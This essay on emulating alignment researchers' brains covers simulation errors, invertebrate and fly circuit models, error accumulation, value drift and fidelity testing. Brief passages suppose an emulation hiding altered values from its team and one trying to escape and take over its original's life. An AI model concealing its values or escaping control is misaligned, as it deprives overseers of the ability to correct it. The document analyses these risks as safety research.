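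Rounding could spoil learning in another way. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, but some brain models use only eight, which allows 256 different strengths for a synapse. Neighbouring strengths are then about 0.4% of the full range apart. If an experience should strengthen the synapse by 0.1% of the range, the computer rounds the change to zero each time the experience occurs. The copy could learn from dramatic events but not from the many small ones that give a researcher much of her judgement. Programmers can reduce the problem by rounding up or down at random, so small changes register some of the time.

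Numerical defects are probably the easiest to find, because the team can rerun the same model with a shorter time step and more precise numbers and see whether its behaviour changes. They don't need further information about the original to do this.

### Can modellers ignore what they do not understand?

Robin Hanson is more optimistic than Byrnes about leaving out biological detail. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, Hanson argues that the brain's main function is to process signals, and that it evolved to do so robustly. The parts of a neuron that carry signals should therefore be fairly isolated from the cell's other processes. Artificial ears and eyes already work without reproducing all the biology they replace, and most signals in the brain are spikes, which are easy to tell apart from other activity. He concludes that emulating the signal processing of every cell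 would be enough to emulate the whole brain.

Hanson is surely right that brains tolerate a lot of irrelevant disturbance, since a person's train of thought survives a mild fever or a cup of coffee. But his argument doesn't show which processes carry signals. Before Leng and others worked out the oxytocin system, a modeller could easily have dismissed chemicals leaking from dendrites as irrelevant. Hanson's comparison with artificial ears is also too favourable, because people who receive them usually spend months learning to interpret the new signals, and an emulation would have no healthy brain to compensate for its faults. Hanson expects us to understand brain cells well enough "within a millennium at the most", so his argument is much better support for the possibility of emulation than for trusting the first copies.

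Byrnes would rather work out what each part of the brain is for and build the emulation from that understanding. If modellers know what gene expression does in some region, they can estimate what they lose by leaving it out, and perhaps find a substitute. Without that knowledge, they can tell from a mismatch between the model and the data that something is wrong, but have little idea what it is or how much it matters. Even a good match would leave them unsure whether it was close enough. A participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan similarly feared that a project might keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data very well.

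The dispute therefore turns on how much error a brain circuit can absorb, and experiments on small circuits give a partial answer.

### Different settings, same rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about thirty neurons, drives the muscles of a lobster's stomach. Its pyloric circuit makes three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. Researchers have known the ganglion's wiring for decades, but according to a book Byrnes cites, they still can't fully explain how even small parts of it work.

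Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely a circuit like this has to be tuned. They built a simplified model of three cells and seven synapses, with five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴). About 20% produced the three bursts in the right order.

They then applied a stricter test, based on recordings of the real rhythm in 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of it, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the model circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits had very little else in common. Across them, six of the seven synapses took every strength the researchers had tried, from zero to the maximum, while the seventh was nearly always weak.

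If very different settings can produce the same rhythm, an emulation may not need every setting to be exactly right. But 97.8% of the combinations failed the stricter test. In those that worked, some values made up for others, and copying errors would not preserve that balance. Filling the gaps with average values could be especially risky. Golowasch and colleagues found in 2002 that averaging the settings of model neurons that fired correctly could produce a neuron that did not.

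The result also limits what a copy's normal behaviour can show. Two circuits can produce the same rhythm under ordinary conditions but respond differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic circuit, which can shift the timing of its bursts and so reveal differences in how strongly its neurons are connected. Similarly, a copy might answer familiar questions as the original researcher would but judge a new alignment method differently.

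Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether real circuits vary as much as the models suggest. Lobsters may not use all the combinations of settings that work in a model, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer combinations might work if the circuit also had to keep working as brain chemistry changed. If real brains use only a narrow set of combinations, a copy has less room for error than the model implies.

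Later work on the same circuit suggests that the type of error matters too. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that altering synapses disrupted the model's rhythm less than altering membrane properties. If this holds more widely, it is unfortunate for emulation, because a connectome describes the synapses but contains little information about the membranes.

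### What a connectome determines

In the lobster study, some circuits with identical synapses but different cells produced completely different rhythms. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar asked more generally how far wiring determines activity. They built an artificial "teacher" network to represent the real brain and a "student" network to represent the model. The student had exactly the same synaptic strengths as the teacher but started with the wrong values for other properties, such as how readily each neuron responds. They then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

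The researchers found that the shared wiring often did little to constrain the network's behaviour. A student could learn to produce the right output while most of its neurons behaved differently from the teacher's. But if they also trained the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it often predicted the rest correctly. The number of recordings needed depended more on how complicated the network's activity was than on how many neurons it had.

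This is one of the more hopeful results for emulation, since nobody is likely to record every neuron in a living person. But the student model had a perfect connectome and equations of broadly the right form, and a team copying a researcher would have neither. The team could also record her brain only during whatever she was doing at the time, which might not include the activity that occurs when she changes her mind about a proof. A model fitted to recordings from only part of a circuit can also match the recorded neurons by a mechanism that the brain does not use. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) likewise argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic models of spiking networks remain underconstrained even with the best available wiring data.

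Knowing a circuit's function can supply some of the missing information. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, gave a model the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and adjusted its unknown values until it could detect motion. Its individual neurons then responded much as the real ones do. This supports Byrnes's view that such knowledge helps, but the method will be hard to apply to a researcher's judgement because nobody can specify the task of judging research well enough to train a model on it.

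### The fly brain model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built the best-known model of a whole adult brain, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled about 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly, using its connectome and software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. Every neuron follows the same rule: it rests at −52 millivolts, adds up its inputs, leaks back towards rest, and fires if it reaches −45 millivolts. The model's only free parameter was how strongly a single synapse affects the next neuron.

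The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed. At a standard level of stimulation, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring. In all, they checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments on flies, and 91% were consistent.

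One experiment, which supplied 106 of the 164 predictions, raises that percentage. The team used light to activate one type of neuron at a time and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and four did. It was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%. Without this experiment, overall accuracy falls to 84%, which is still impressive for a model with such simple neurons.

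The mistakes are informative because the researchers could explain some of them. One type of neuron, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis but had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a third, Roundup, that helps activate MN9. In a living fly, Phantom probably works by silencing Scapula, which stops it from inhibiting Roundup. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Scapula was already silent and inhibiting it changed nothing. The pathway's wiring was in the model, but a wrong assumption about background activity kept it from working.

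Another type of neuron, Usnea, affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it uses neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model omits. When they reduced the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea cells only, the flies behaved much as if Usnea had been silent. They expect the model to do badly wherever such signals, or constant background inhibition, are important. The model also omits the animal's internal state, such as hunger, and electrical junctions between neurons. A human emulation with the same omissions might be worst at knowing when to keep working on a problem.

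### Emulations of worms, fish, flies and mice

Shiu has since joined Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that works on brain emulation. In March 2026 the company showed a video in which his brain model controlled a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed. Some people called it an uploaded fly, and critics objected. The model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains most of the circuitry for moving the legs, so other software had to turn a few signals from the brain into steps. The critics have a point, because a lifelike walk is little evidence that the brain model is accurate if other software produces the walking. The demonstration did connect sensing, brain activity and movement in a loop, which the 2024 study had not done.

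In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed progress in several species and called the fly model successful. Shiu, a co-author, disclosed that he holds shares in Eon, so he may have a financial interest in that judgement.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten reconstructions of whole nervous systems | About half of the neurons | Simulations with a body reproduce basic behaviours |
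| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Incomplete | About 80% of the brain | Researchers are collecting enough data to attempt an emulation |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Female brain and male central nervous system, both fully proofread | Less than the whole brain | Whole-brain model predicts parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Selected regions | Detailed models of small pieces of cortex |

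The worm is the most discouraging case, because researchers have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s and still cannot reproduce all its behaviour from the neurons up. Thiergart attributed some of the delay to how few people and how little money were involved. Byrnes does not regard the worm as decisive, because davidad worked on emulating it and remained hopeful about human emulation. But while researchers cannot yet copy the worm's 300 neurons, they have little basis for deciding which details they could safely omit from a human brain's 86 billion.

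*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks whose starting connections and layout came from nearly 12,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. They did better at decision-making tasks than networks without that information, which suggests that mouse wiring is useful to engineers. But a network can get better at a task without becoming more like the mouse.

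Even the best recordings of brain activity miss a lot. Those that cover most of a brain usually take one to 30 snapshots a second, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. They run for only minutes or hours, often with the animal's head held still, so a model could match all of them and still learn quite differently from the animal over the following week.

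## How a small defect can lead to a wrong conclusion

Suppose the scan was good and the equations were nearly right, so the copy of an alignment researcher thinks almost as she did. How much the remaining difference matters depends on which part of her thinking it affects. A defect that makes the copy take an extra hour over a proof delays the team by an hour, but one that makes it accept its own proof an hour too soon can ruin the whole project. Until that happens, a copy with the second defect will look faster than a copy with the first.

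### Defects of skill, values and judgement

A defect of skill makes the copy worse at its work. It calculates slowly, forgets a definition it read that morning, or needs three attempts at a proof the original would have managed in one. Much of this shows up in the results, because proofs fail and programs crash. The team can also compensate with more computing time or better notes.

A defect of values changes what the copy cares about. For example, it might care more about being allowed to stop than about whether its answer is true. If such a copy kept all the original's skill and used it to hide the change, it could do more harm in one act than a forgetful copy could do in years. But copying errors seem unlikely to produce that combination, since a missed synapse or a badly rounded number doesn't favour any particular plan. Apathy or irritability seems more likely, and people are fairly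 good at noticing those in colleagues.

The team's treatment of the copy may be a more likely cause of hostile values. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), an online essay, gives the example of an emulation whose original forces it to work constantly for no reward. The emulation might try to escape and take over the original's life, which it would remember as its own. A team that made a copy work on one problem for a subjective century would be treating it in much the same way, and could create the same risk even if the copying were perfect.

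A copy with a defect of judgement is able and willing to do the work but reaches wrong conclusions. For example, it stops looking for counterexamples too early, or fails to notice that two of its own results conflict. Wrong dopamine settings or averaged synaptic strengths could each have this effect. A defect of judgement could also produce a copy that is never satisfied with the evidence. That copy would waste time and reject sound methods, but it would not declare an unsafe method safe.

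In most engineering, an overconfident designer eventually discovers the mistake when the bridge sags or the engine overheats. In alignment, that discovery may come too late. Until then, the team has to rely on the copy's sense of whether it has looked hard enough for problems, because its other members can't check the whole argument themselves. A defect of judgement can damage that sense. Asking the copy whether it is sure won't help much, because it will sincerely answer yes, much as some people with brain injuries are unaware of what they have lost.

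### A project with 200 decisions

A simple model shows how small differences in judgement add up. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often alignment researchers make critical mistakes.

Suppose a project requires 200 critical decisions, such as which assumption to adopt or which experiment to believe, and one uncorrected mistake is enough to make the final answer wrong. Each decision has the same probability *p* of going wrong. The researcher catches a share *c* of her mistakes in time to correct them, and whether she gets one decision right has no bearing on the others. The probability that the project comes out right is then

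(1 − *p*(1 − *c*))²⁰⁰

If 0.1% of a researcher's decisions end in an uncorrected mistake, the project succeeds 82% of the time. If 0.5% do, it succeeds only 37% of the time. Colleagues would struggle to tell the two researchers apart. If they reviewed 50 decisions by each, they would find no uncorrected mistakes 95% of the time for the better researcher and 78% for the worse one.

Now suppose the original makes a mistake in 0.5% of her decisions but catches nine in ten of these mistakes. Her projects succeed 90% of the time. The table compares her with three possible copies.

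| Researcher | Decisions that go wrong at first | Share of mistakes caught | Mistakes corrected per project, on average | Projects that come out right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original | 0.5% | 9 in 10 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Copy that makes twice as many mistakes | 1% | 9 in 10 | 1.8 | 82% |
| Copy that makes five times as many mistakes | 2.5% | 9 in 10 | 4.5 | 61% |
| Copy that catches fewer mistakes | 0.5% | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 61% |

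The last copy makes no more mistakes than the original researcher, but it misses half of them, while she missed a tenth. It therefore leaves five times as many mistakes uncorrected, so its projects fail as often as those of a copy that makes five times as many mistakes but still misses only a tenth.

The copy that makes more mistakes corrects itself four or five times in a typical project, and somebody on the team would probably ask why. The copy that catches fewer mistakes corrects itself less often than the original did, so a manager who took frequent corrections as a sign of trouble would think it had improved.

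### When the assumptions fail

The model treats every decision as essential, which overstates the risk of failure. Research often survives a bad choice, because another line of work reaches the same result or the choice turns out not to matter. If only 40 of the 200 decisions were essential, the original would succeed 98% of the time and the copy that catches half its mistakes 90%. But a long project may involve far more than 200 essential decisions. With 1,000, the original would succeed 61% of the time and the copy 8%. This is a problem for the plan, because its main attraction is that copies can do centuries of work.

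The model also assumes that mistakes are independent. If they cluster, more projects succeed at the same average error rate, because the mistakes fall in fewer projects. Suppose the 200 decisions come in 20 groups of ten, and the copy gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. The copy that catches half its mistakes would then succeed 95% of the time instead of 61%.

A researcher is less likely to succeed if what causes her mistakes also keeps her from catching them. Suppose a fifth of the original's mistakes come from blind spots and she never catches those, though she still catches nine in ten of the rest. Her success rate falls from 90% to 76%. Having a second copy check the work would not recover the loss, because it would have the same blind spots.

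The decisions also differ in difficulty, and the last one, whether the method is safe, is probably much harder than the rest. If the original got that one wrong a fifth of the time, even after checking, she would succeed 72% of the time instead of 90%, even if she did as well as before on the other 199.

Experiments and outside reviewers can reveal some of the mistakes a researcher misses. If they revealed half of the mistakes missed by the copy that catches one in two, its success rate would rise from 61% to 78%. They will help most with the parts of the project whose results can be checked, and least with the final verdict.

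### Drift over subjective decades

The model holds the copy's ability to catch mistakes constant, but a mind that runs for decades will change. Suppose a copy begins by catching nine mistakes in ten, and this rate falls by 2% of its value each year, too slowly for anyone to notice from one year to the next. After 29 years, which take only fifteen weeks at 100 times human speed, the copy catches just half its mistakes.

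The original might have declined just as much over 29 years, but her colleagues would have worked beside her the whole time. The copy's human colleagues would have had only fifteen weeks with it, and perhaps a few conversations. If one of them took ten minutes to answer a question, the copy would wait nearly 17 hours, so it would probably spend most of its time with other copies of itself. Nobody has ever worked on one problem for a century, so the longer a copy runs, the less we can rely on what we know about how human minds turn out.

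Some drift is desirable, because the team wants the copy to change its mind when it finds a good reason. But a copy that has found a good reason and one whose standards have slipped can both report that they used to doubt the method and no longer do.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* distinguishes two claims about whether an emulation would stay loyal to the person it was copied from. "Weak upload sufficiency" is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about the original person. If such an emulation came to control everything, it would protect her and try to make her life better. "Strong upload sufficiency" is the claim that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with the original person. It could even act only to fulfil the wishes she had before the scan, with no special concern for its own welfare.

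The essay's author is confident of the weak claim, except under incompetent schemes such as running an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. (At that speed, an hour's meeting with a human would last nearly fourteen months for the emulation.) The author thinks the strong claim is roughly true of some people but not others. Even when it is true, the author expects an emulation made from a single scan to drift unless somebody takes precautions. It would have to keep studying the original person to keep up with what she wants, and under most conditions the close alignment would eventually decline to the weak kind, or worse.

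If the scan killed the original researcher, her emulation would have nobody to study. The team could keep an unused copy from the first day and consult that instead, but it would know only what she thought on the day of the scan. Loyalty is also a matter of values, so an emulation devoted to the original could still be wrong about alignment, for example because it is too easily satisfied with its own proofs.

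In the comments, one reader said that his values had changed over ten years and that a much faster copy of him would soon diverge. He added that the copy's experience would also differ, since it would find conversations duller but get better at them. The essay's author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so the change need not be bad.

The reader put about 70% of that endorsement down to the near-tautology that people value what they currently value, and another 20% to justifying their choices afterwards. He guessed that only about 10% was genuine agreement, meaning his earlier self would have approved of the change if asked. He could easily imagine being horrified by a version of himself that had drifted for centuries. The author answered that "past me endorses current me" and that minds are much more stable once they mature. The reader agreed that they become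 more stable, but said even much older people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

The author was defending a habit of mind that most people have, and the reader was asking whether that habit is evidence of anything. I think the reader has the stronger case about research. A copy whose standards had slipped would judge the slip by its new standards and probably approve. Approval counts only if it comes from the copy as it was on its first day, after it has seen the reasons for the change.

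davidad is more hopeful about where human values lead. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he thinks cultural evolution has put them in a "basin of attraction" from which reflection leads towards what is actually good. He regards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, as the main point on which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree. If he is right, long reflection might improve a faithful copy's values. But a bad enough defect could move the copy out of the basin, and reflection won't reliably repair the faculty that decides when to stop reflecting.

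### What a perfect copy would achieve

A team of copies with no defects would have the same chance of being right as the original, and alignment researchers disagree sharply about how good that chance is. One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* guessed that a century of ordinary research would end in a fatal non-solution. The commenter was apparently Yudkowsky, since *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a dialogue about making safety researchers more capable, quotes the comment word for word and attributes it to him.

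The exchange began with a claim that faster researchers would not be enough to solve alignment, but that uploading should also make it possible to upgrade them. The optimist who replied thought a century of ordinary research would probably be enough. If so, getting faster researchers would be at least as hard as solving alignment, because anyone who had them could use them to solve it.

Two people who replied to Yudkowsky asked what he was assuming. One asked whether he meant today's mix of researchers, and whether his guess would also hold for the top tenth of them or for many copies of Yudkowsky alone. The other asked whether he assumed that somebody would build the AI when the century ended, using whichever solution sounded best. If not, this person said, he seemed to be claiming that he could already see that most approaches would fail, but that a whole community still wouldn't see it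 after a hundred years. The second person also asked whether it would matter if Yudkowsky could choose the community's members.

These are good questions to ask about the emulation proposal, because the team chooses whom to copy. The team could also let the copies stop at the end of the century and report that they had found nothing. That would be disappointing but much safer than a false solution, and only researchers with good judgement would be likely to report it.

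Yudkowsky gave more of his reasoning in a Twitter post, which a reader copied into the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that this civilisation and its "academic bureaucracy" cannot tell whether alignment work is "real or bogus", so he no longer believed that it would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work unless it first made people more intelligent. Part of this complaint is about institutions, and a small group of copies could do without journals and grant committees. But someone in the group would still have to recognise a bogus solution, and people outside would have to recognise that the group had done so.

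The reader who copied the post was Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, but he doubted that anyone could be so certain this far ahead about how hard the problem is. By his account, he had argued since 2011 for making people more intelligent first, and MIRI had disagreed because it was too confident of solving alignment quickly. He suspected it was now too confident in the other direction. If that account is fair, a perfect copy of a leading MIRI researcher from 2011 would have started work with a very different view of how hard alignment is from the one its original held in 2024.

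Yudkowsky's pessimism was also unusual among his colleagues. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a commenter complained that almost nobody outside a core group at MIRI thought it impossible to align AI built by roughly current methods, and that every other researcher they knew considered it possible, if perhaps very hard. Even at MIRI, Nate Soares described alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem. He had lost hope mainly because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. If he is right, the choice of whom to copy matters a great deal, because a thousand faithful copies of someone who avoids the hard parts would probably avoid them too.

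Another commenter on MIRI's update thought that unenhanced researchers might solve alignment within ten years. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had attempted an original approach, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists were in a similar position, and spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up the old picture of space and time, even after Einstein published the theory.

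The commenter told this story to show that a field can look hopeless shortly before it succeeds, but it is less encouraging for someone choosing whom to copy. Lorentz lived for more than twenty years after Einstein published the answer and still preferred the ether. A perfect copy of him would probably have gone on preferring it for longer. Physics got past the problem because a different person thought about it, which is a reason to copy several people who disagree.

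Yudkowsky was guessing about the century, and the optimist gave no more evidence than he did. The team can't look up the original researcher's chance of success, just as it can't look up her verdict on a new method. Even a correct answer might not be enough. A commenter on davidad's plan thought that emulated researchers might produce something useful, only for everyone to ignore it.

### Whose values a faithful copy has

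Faithful copying also preserves the original's disagreements with other people. *3. Uploading*, from a series of essays on AI and ethics, warns against assuming that an emulation must be aligned with human values because it has them. Having human desires is different from wanting other people to get what they desire. Joseph Stalin had human desires, and people lock their doors because their neighbours have human desires too. By the essay's standard, a fully aligned agent would want nothing for itself and would stay alive only to keep helping others, which is more selfless than even devoted parents are.

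The essay's strong conclusion is that emulations able to improve themselves would compete with one another and with everyone else, so society would need an aligned AI to police them. That would defeat the purpose of emulating researchers, which is to find out how to align an AI. The argument is most convincing for emulations that hold power and can upgrade themselves. A copy that only writes reports is much less dangerous, although it has considerable influence if people rely on its reports to release an AI system.

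Even an honest judgement about whether a method is safe depends partly on values. Suppose two researchers agree that a method has a 2% chance of failing disastrously. One calls it safe enough because she thinks millions of people would die during a delay, while the other would wait. A perfect copy of either researcher would give the same answer as the original, and the team using the copy could easily mistake a preference about risk for a technical finding.

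The scan kills the person being copied, which narrows the choice further. One commenter on davidad's plan expected few people to volunteer for certain death and a probably degraded copy, and feared that some who did would be fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts and mountaineers, who also risk their lives, and one said he would probably volunteer if he knew he was about to die of cancer. But the volunteer must also be one of the few people able to judge alignment work, and the team may not find one whose values it would have chosen.

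The essay on uploading as alignment proposes emulating more than ten people, at least once the technology has been well tested. If some turned out to be dangerous, the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. The essay also proposes selecting the first few batches for philosophical ability, but a commenter objected that such people would not be representative of humanity. A reader of *3. Uploading* suggested editing, monitoring and controlling an emulated person. The reader expected the result to be far better aligned than a relatively unknown artificial neural network, but admitted that this would be dystopian. Each edit would also weaken the reason for copying a particular researcher, because her track record would become a poorer guide to what the copy would do.

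Upgrading has the same drawback. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to become more intelligent, perhaps through uploading, before solving alignment. In the 200-decision model, repairing the copy that catches half its mistakes raises its success rate from 61% to the original's 90%, which is the most that fidelity can provide. If the original would have succeeded only 61% of the time, a perfect copy would do no better. The team would then have to improve on the original, with no record of how the improved researcher's judgements had turned out.

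## Testing an emulation against the person it copies

The scan kills the original researcher, so before the scan the team has to collect everything it will compare the copy with, when nobody knows yet which defects the copy will have.

### Before the scan

The person being copied first takes standard tests of memory, attention and reasoning while instruments record what they can of her brain activity. An interviewer then asks about private memories that relatives can confirm but no document mentions, and adds a few events that never happened. A good copy should recall the real events and report no memory of the invented ones, whereas a mere imitation would probably make something up.

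The research questions take most of the time. The team gives her papers, proofs and proposed alignment methods that she has never seen. Some contain flaws the testers know about, and others are sound as far as anyone can tell. For each one she writes whether she accepts the main claim, what its worst weakness is, how confident she is and what she would check next. The testers also record how long she examines each one before she decides to stop, because a copy could usually reach her verdicts and still give up sooner than she did.

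A few weeks later she repeats some of these tests. People often disagree with their own earlier answers, so without a repeat the team can't tell a defect in the emulation from her ordinary variation.

Somebody outside the team then seals a large share of the answers. If the modellers could see them all, a match might show only that they had fitted the model to the answers. The sealed answers should be split into several batches, because once the modellers open a batch to find out what went wrong, they can't use it as a test again.

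The copy will have the original's memories of taking the tests, so it may agree with her because it remembers what she wrote. The original has the same advantage when she repeats a test, so the comparison is reasonably fair if the gap between her two sittings matches the gap between her first sitting and the scan. But a copy with a good memory and poor judgement could still do well. To guard against this, the testers can prepare pairs of papers that contain the same kind of flaw in different settings. The original reviews one paper from each pair before the scan, and the copy reviews the other.

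### Linssen and Koene's battery

When the copy first runs, the team needs a broad set of comparisons, such as the one Linssen and Koene proposed in 2025. They would give the person and the emulation the same battery of tests and define fidelity as how closely their score profiles match. They wanted the scores to guide builders as well as buyers, by showing which reductions in detail or computing power make a noticeable difference.

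The battery starts with network activity. Two systems with billions of interacting cells have no simple basis for comparison, so Linssen and Koene list many measures, including how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how strongly the firing of different cells is correlated, whether particular patterns recur and how closely cells synchronise. No single measure is enough. For example, a neuron that fires ten evenly spaced spikes a second has the same average rate as one that fires all ten in a burst, and only the intervals distinguish them. Testers would examine the network both at rest and when it responds to a stimulus.

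Linssen and Koene acknowledge that such scores are hard to interpret, because nobody can yet read the meaning of spikes in general. A mismatch is a good reason to recheck the model, but a match in the few cells recorded is weak evidence that the copy weighs arguments as she did.

The battery then moves on to psychological tests, many of which clinicians have used for decades:

- In the N-back task, the subject watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown, say, three places earlier. A copy that lost track of arguments halfway down the page should do badly at this.
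- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the subject has to work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes.
- The Tower of London tests planning, and the Stroop test measures how well somebody can name the colour of the ink when the word spells out a different colour.
- In the Paced Auditory Serial Addition Test, the subject adds up spoken numbers, which takes attention, memory and arithmetic together.

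Linssen and Koene also include language, movement, social understanding, creativity and responses to mystical experiences. They then add tests specific to the person, which check for particular memories or measure aptitude in her field of expertise. They give the aptitude tests only one sentence, although for an emulated researcher these matter more than everything else in the battery.

The copy should match the original person's scores, good or bad. If she was dyslexic, her emulation should be too. The team should investigate a score higher than hers as seriously as a lower one, since a copy that checks its work less will look faster.

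The tests themselves need checking. Linssen and Koene suggest splitting a test in half to see whether both halves give the same result, and checking that different tests of the same ability give consistent results. They point out that no standard battery of tests exists for emulations. Nobody knows which tests are indispensable, which ones overlap or what scores would be good enough. They conclude that even a comprehensive battery is "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for fidelity.

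### Changes caused by uploading itself

Linssen and Koene expect that even a very good emulation would not score exactly as the living person did. Losing the body may well change a person's personality, needs, desires and goals. These changes would confound the comparison, so Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload, under carefully defined conditions.

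This is sensible, but it also gives the team a way to explain away faults in the copy. If the copy seems less patient than the original, the cause could be a wrong dopamine setting or the shock of having no body, and a team that has spent billions on the scan will prefer to blame the shock. The team can best guard against this by writing down, before the scan, which scores may change and by how much. Mood and desire for company might reasonably shift a lot, but the copy's verdict on a ten-line proof should not change.

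The team could also measure some of the expected change in living people. Volunteers could spend several weeks confined to a room, communicating with others only through a screen, and take the same tests before and after. If their impatience rises as much as the copy's did, the copy's circumstances may explain its increase. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers still have bodies and expect to go home.

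An early battery can't detect drift, so the team would have to repeat it as the copy runs.

### Blinded research judgements

To compare research judgement, the team asks the copy to review the sealed papers. An editor should then put its reviews, along with those by the original and several other researchers of similar standing, into the same plain style, so that graders don't recognise the original's favourite phrases. Without knowing who wrote each review, the graders record whether it accepts the paper's claim, which flaw it treats as decisive and how good its reasons are. The copy's reviews should resemble the original's more than the other researchers' reviews do.

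Another option is to ask people who know her to guess which review is hers. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, scores judges who choose between the person and a copy by their "distinguishing advantage", |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is zero for a judge who is right half the time and 0.8 for one who is right 90% of the time. He recommends using strangers, colleagues and close friends as separate groups, because somebody who has known her for years can notice things that a stranger can't. He found no study in which judges had dealt with a supposed copy over weeks or months, which is the period that matters most for research.

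A short test of this kind is too easy to pass. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered ten questions and the language model GPT-3 produced four imitations of each answer. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer only 51% of the time, where guessing at random would give 20%. GPT-3 could therefore write answers that experts mistook for Dennett's, even though it was a weak model by the standards of 2023 and few people would have trusted it to judge whether a philosophical argument was sound.

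### Changing the time step and the numerical precision

To check whether any of the copy's verdicts are artifacts of the simulator, the team can rerun the model with different settings, as Linssen and Koene suggest. It would load the same saved state, give it the same paper and shorten the time step until the verdicts stop changing, then do the same with more precise numbers.

Individual spikes will probably differ between any two runs, because tiny differences grow quickly in a network like the brain, so it is more useful to compare sets of runs. Suppose the copy reviews one alignment method a hundred times at each of two time steps, with slightly different random disturbances in each run. If it calls the method safe in 70 runs with a step of one millisecond and in 40 with a step of a tenth of a millisecond, its opinion depends heavily on a setting that has nothing to do with the original's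 brain. Shorter steps need more computing, so the team might run this test only for a sample of papers and for every verdict it plans to act on.

Stable verdicts across runs rule out only numerical causes. If the equations lack some mechanism, every run will lack it, and the runs may all give the same wrong answer.

### Fidelity relative to the original's own consistency

When the copy disagrees with the original on 15% of the papers, the result could be alarming or excellent, depending on how often she disagrees with herself. A common solution is to divide one rate by the other:

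fidelity = (share of questions on which the copy gives the original's answer) ÷ (share on which she gives the same answer twice)

As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes it, a score of 1 means that a copy matches the person's answers as well as she does herself two weeks later. If the copy agrees with her on 85% of the papers and she agrees with herself on 90%, its score is 0.94.

Nobody has an emulation to test, but researchers have tested language models that imitate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. Participants answered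 the same questions twice, two weeks apart. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports the original result: the model reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adding participants' answers to other survey questions. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their results.

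| Source of the answer | Agreement with the person | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap between the commonest answer and the retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Copy based on demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Copy based on the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Copy based on the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
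| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Someone who knew nothing about the individual and gave the most common answer to every question would score 0.75. The best copy scores 0.92, which is about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the person's own consistency.

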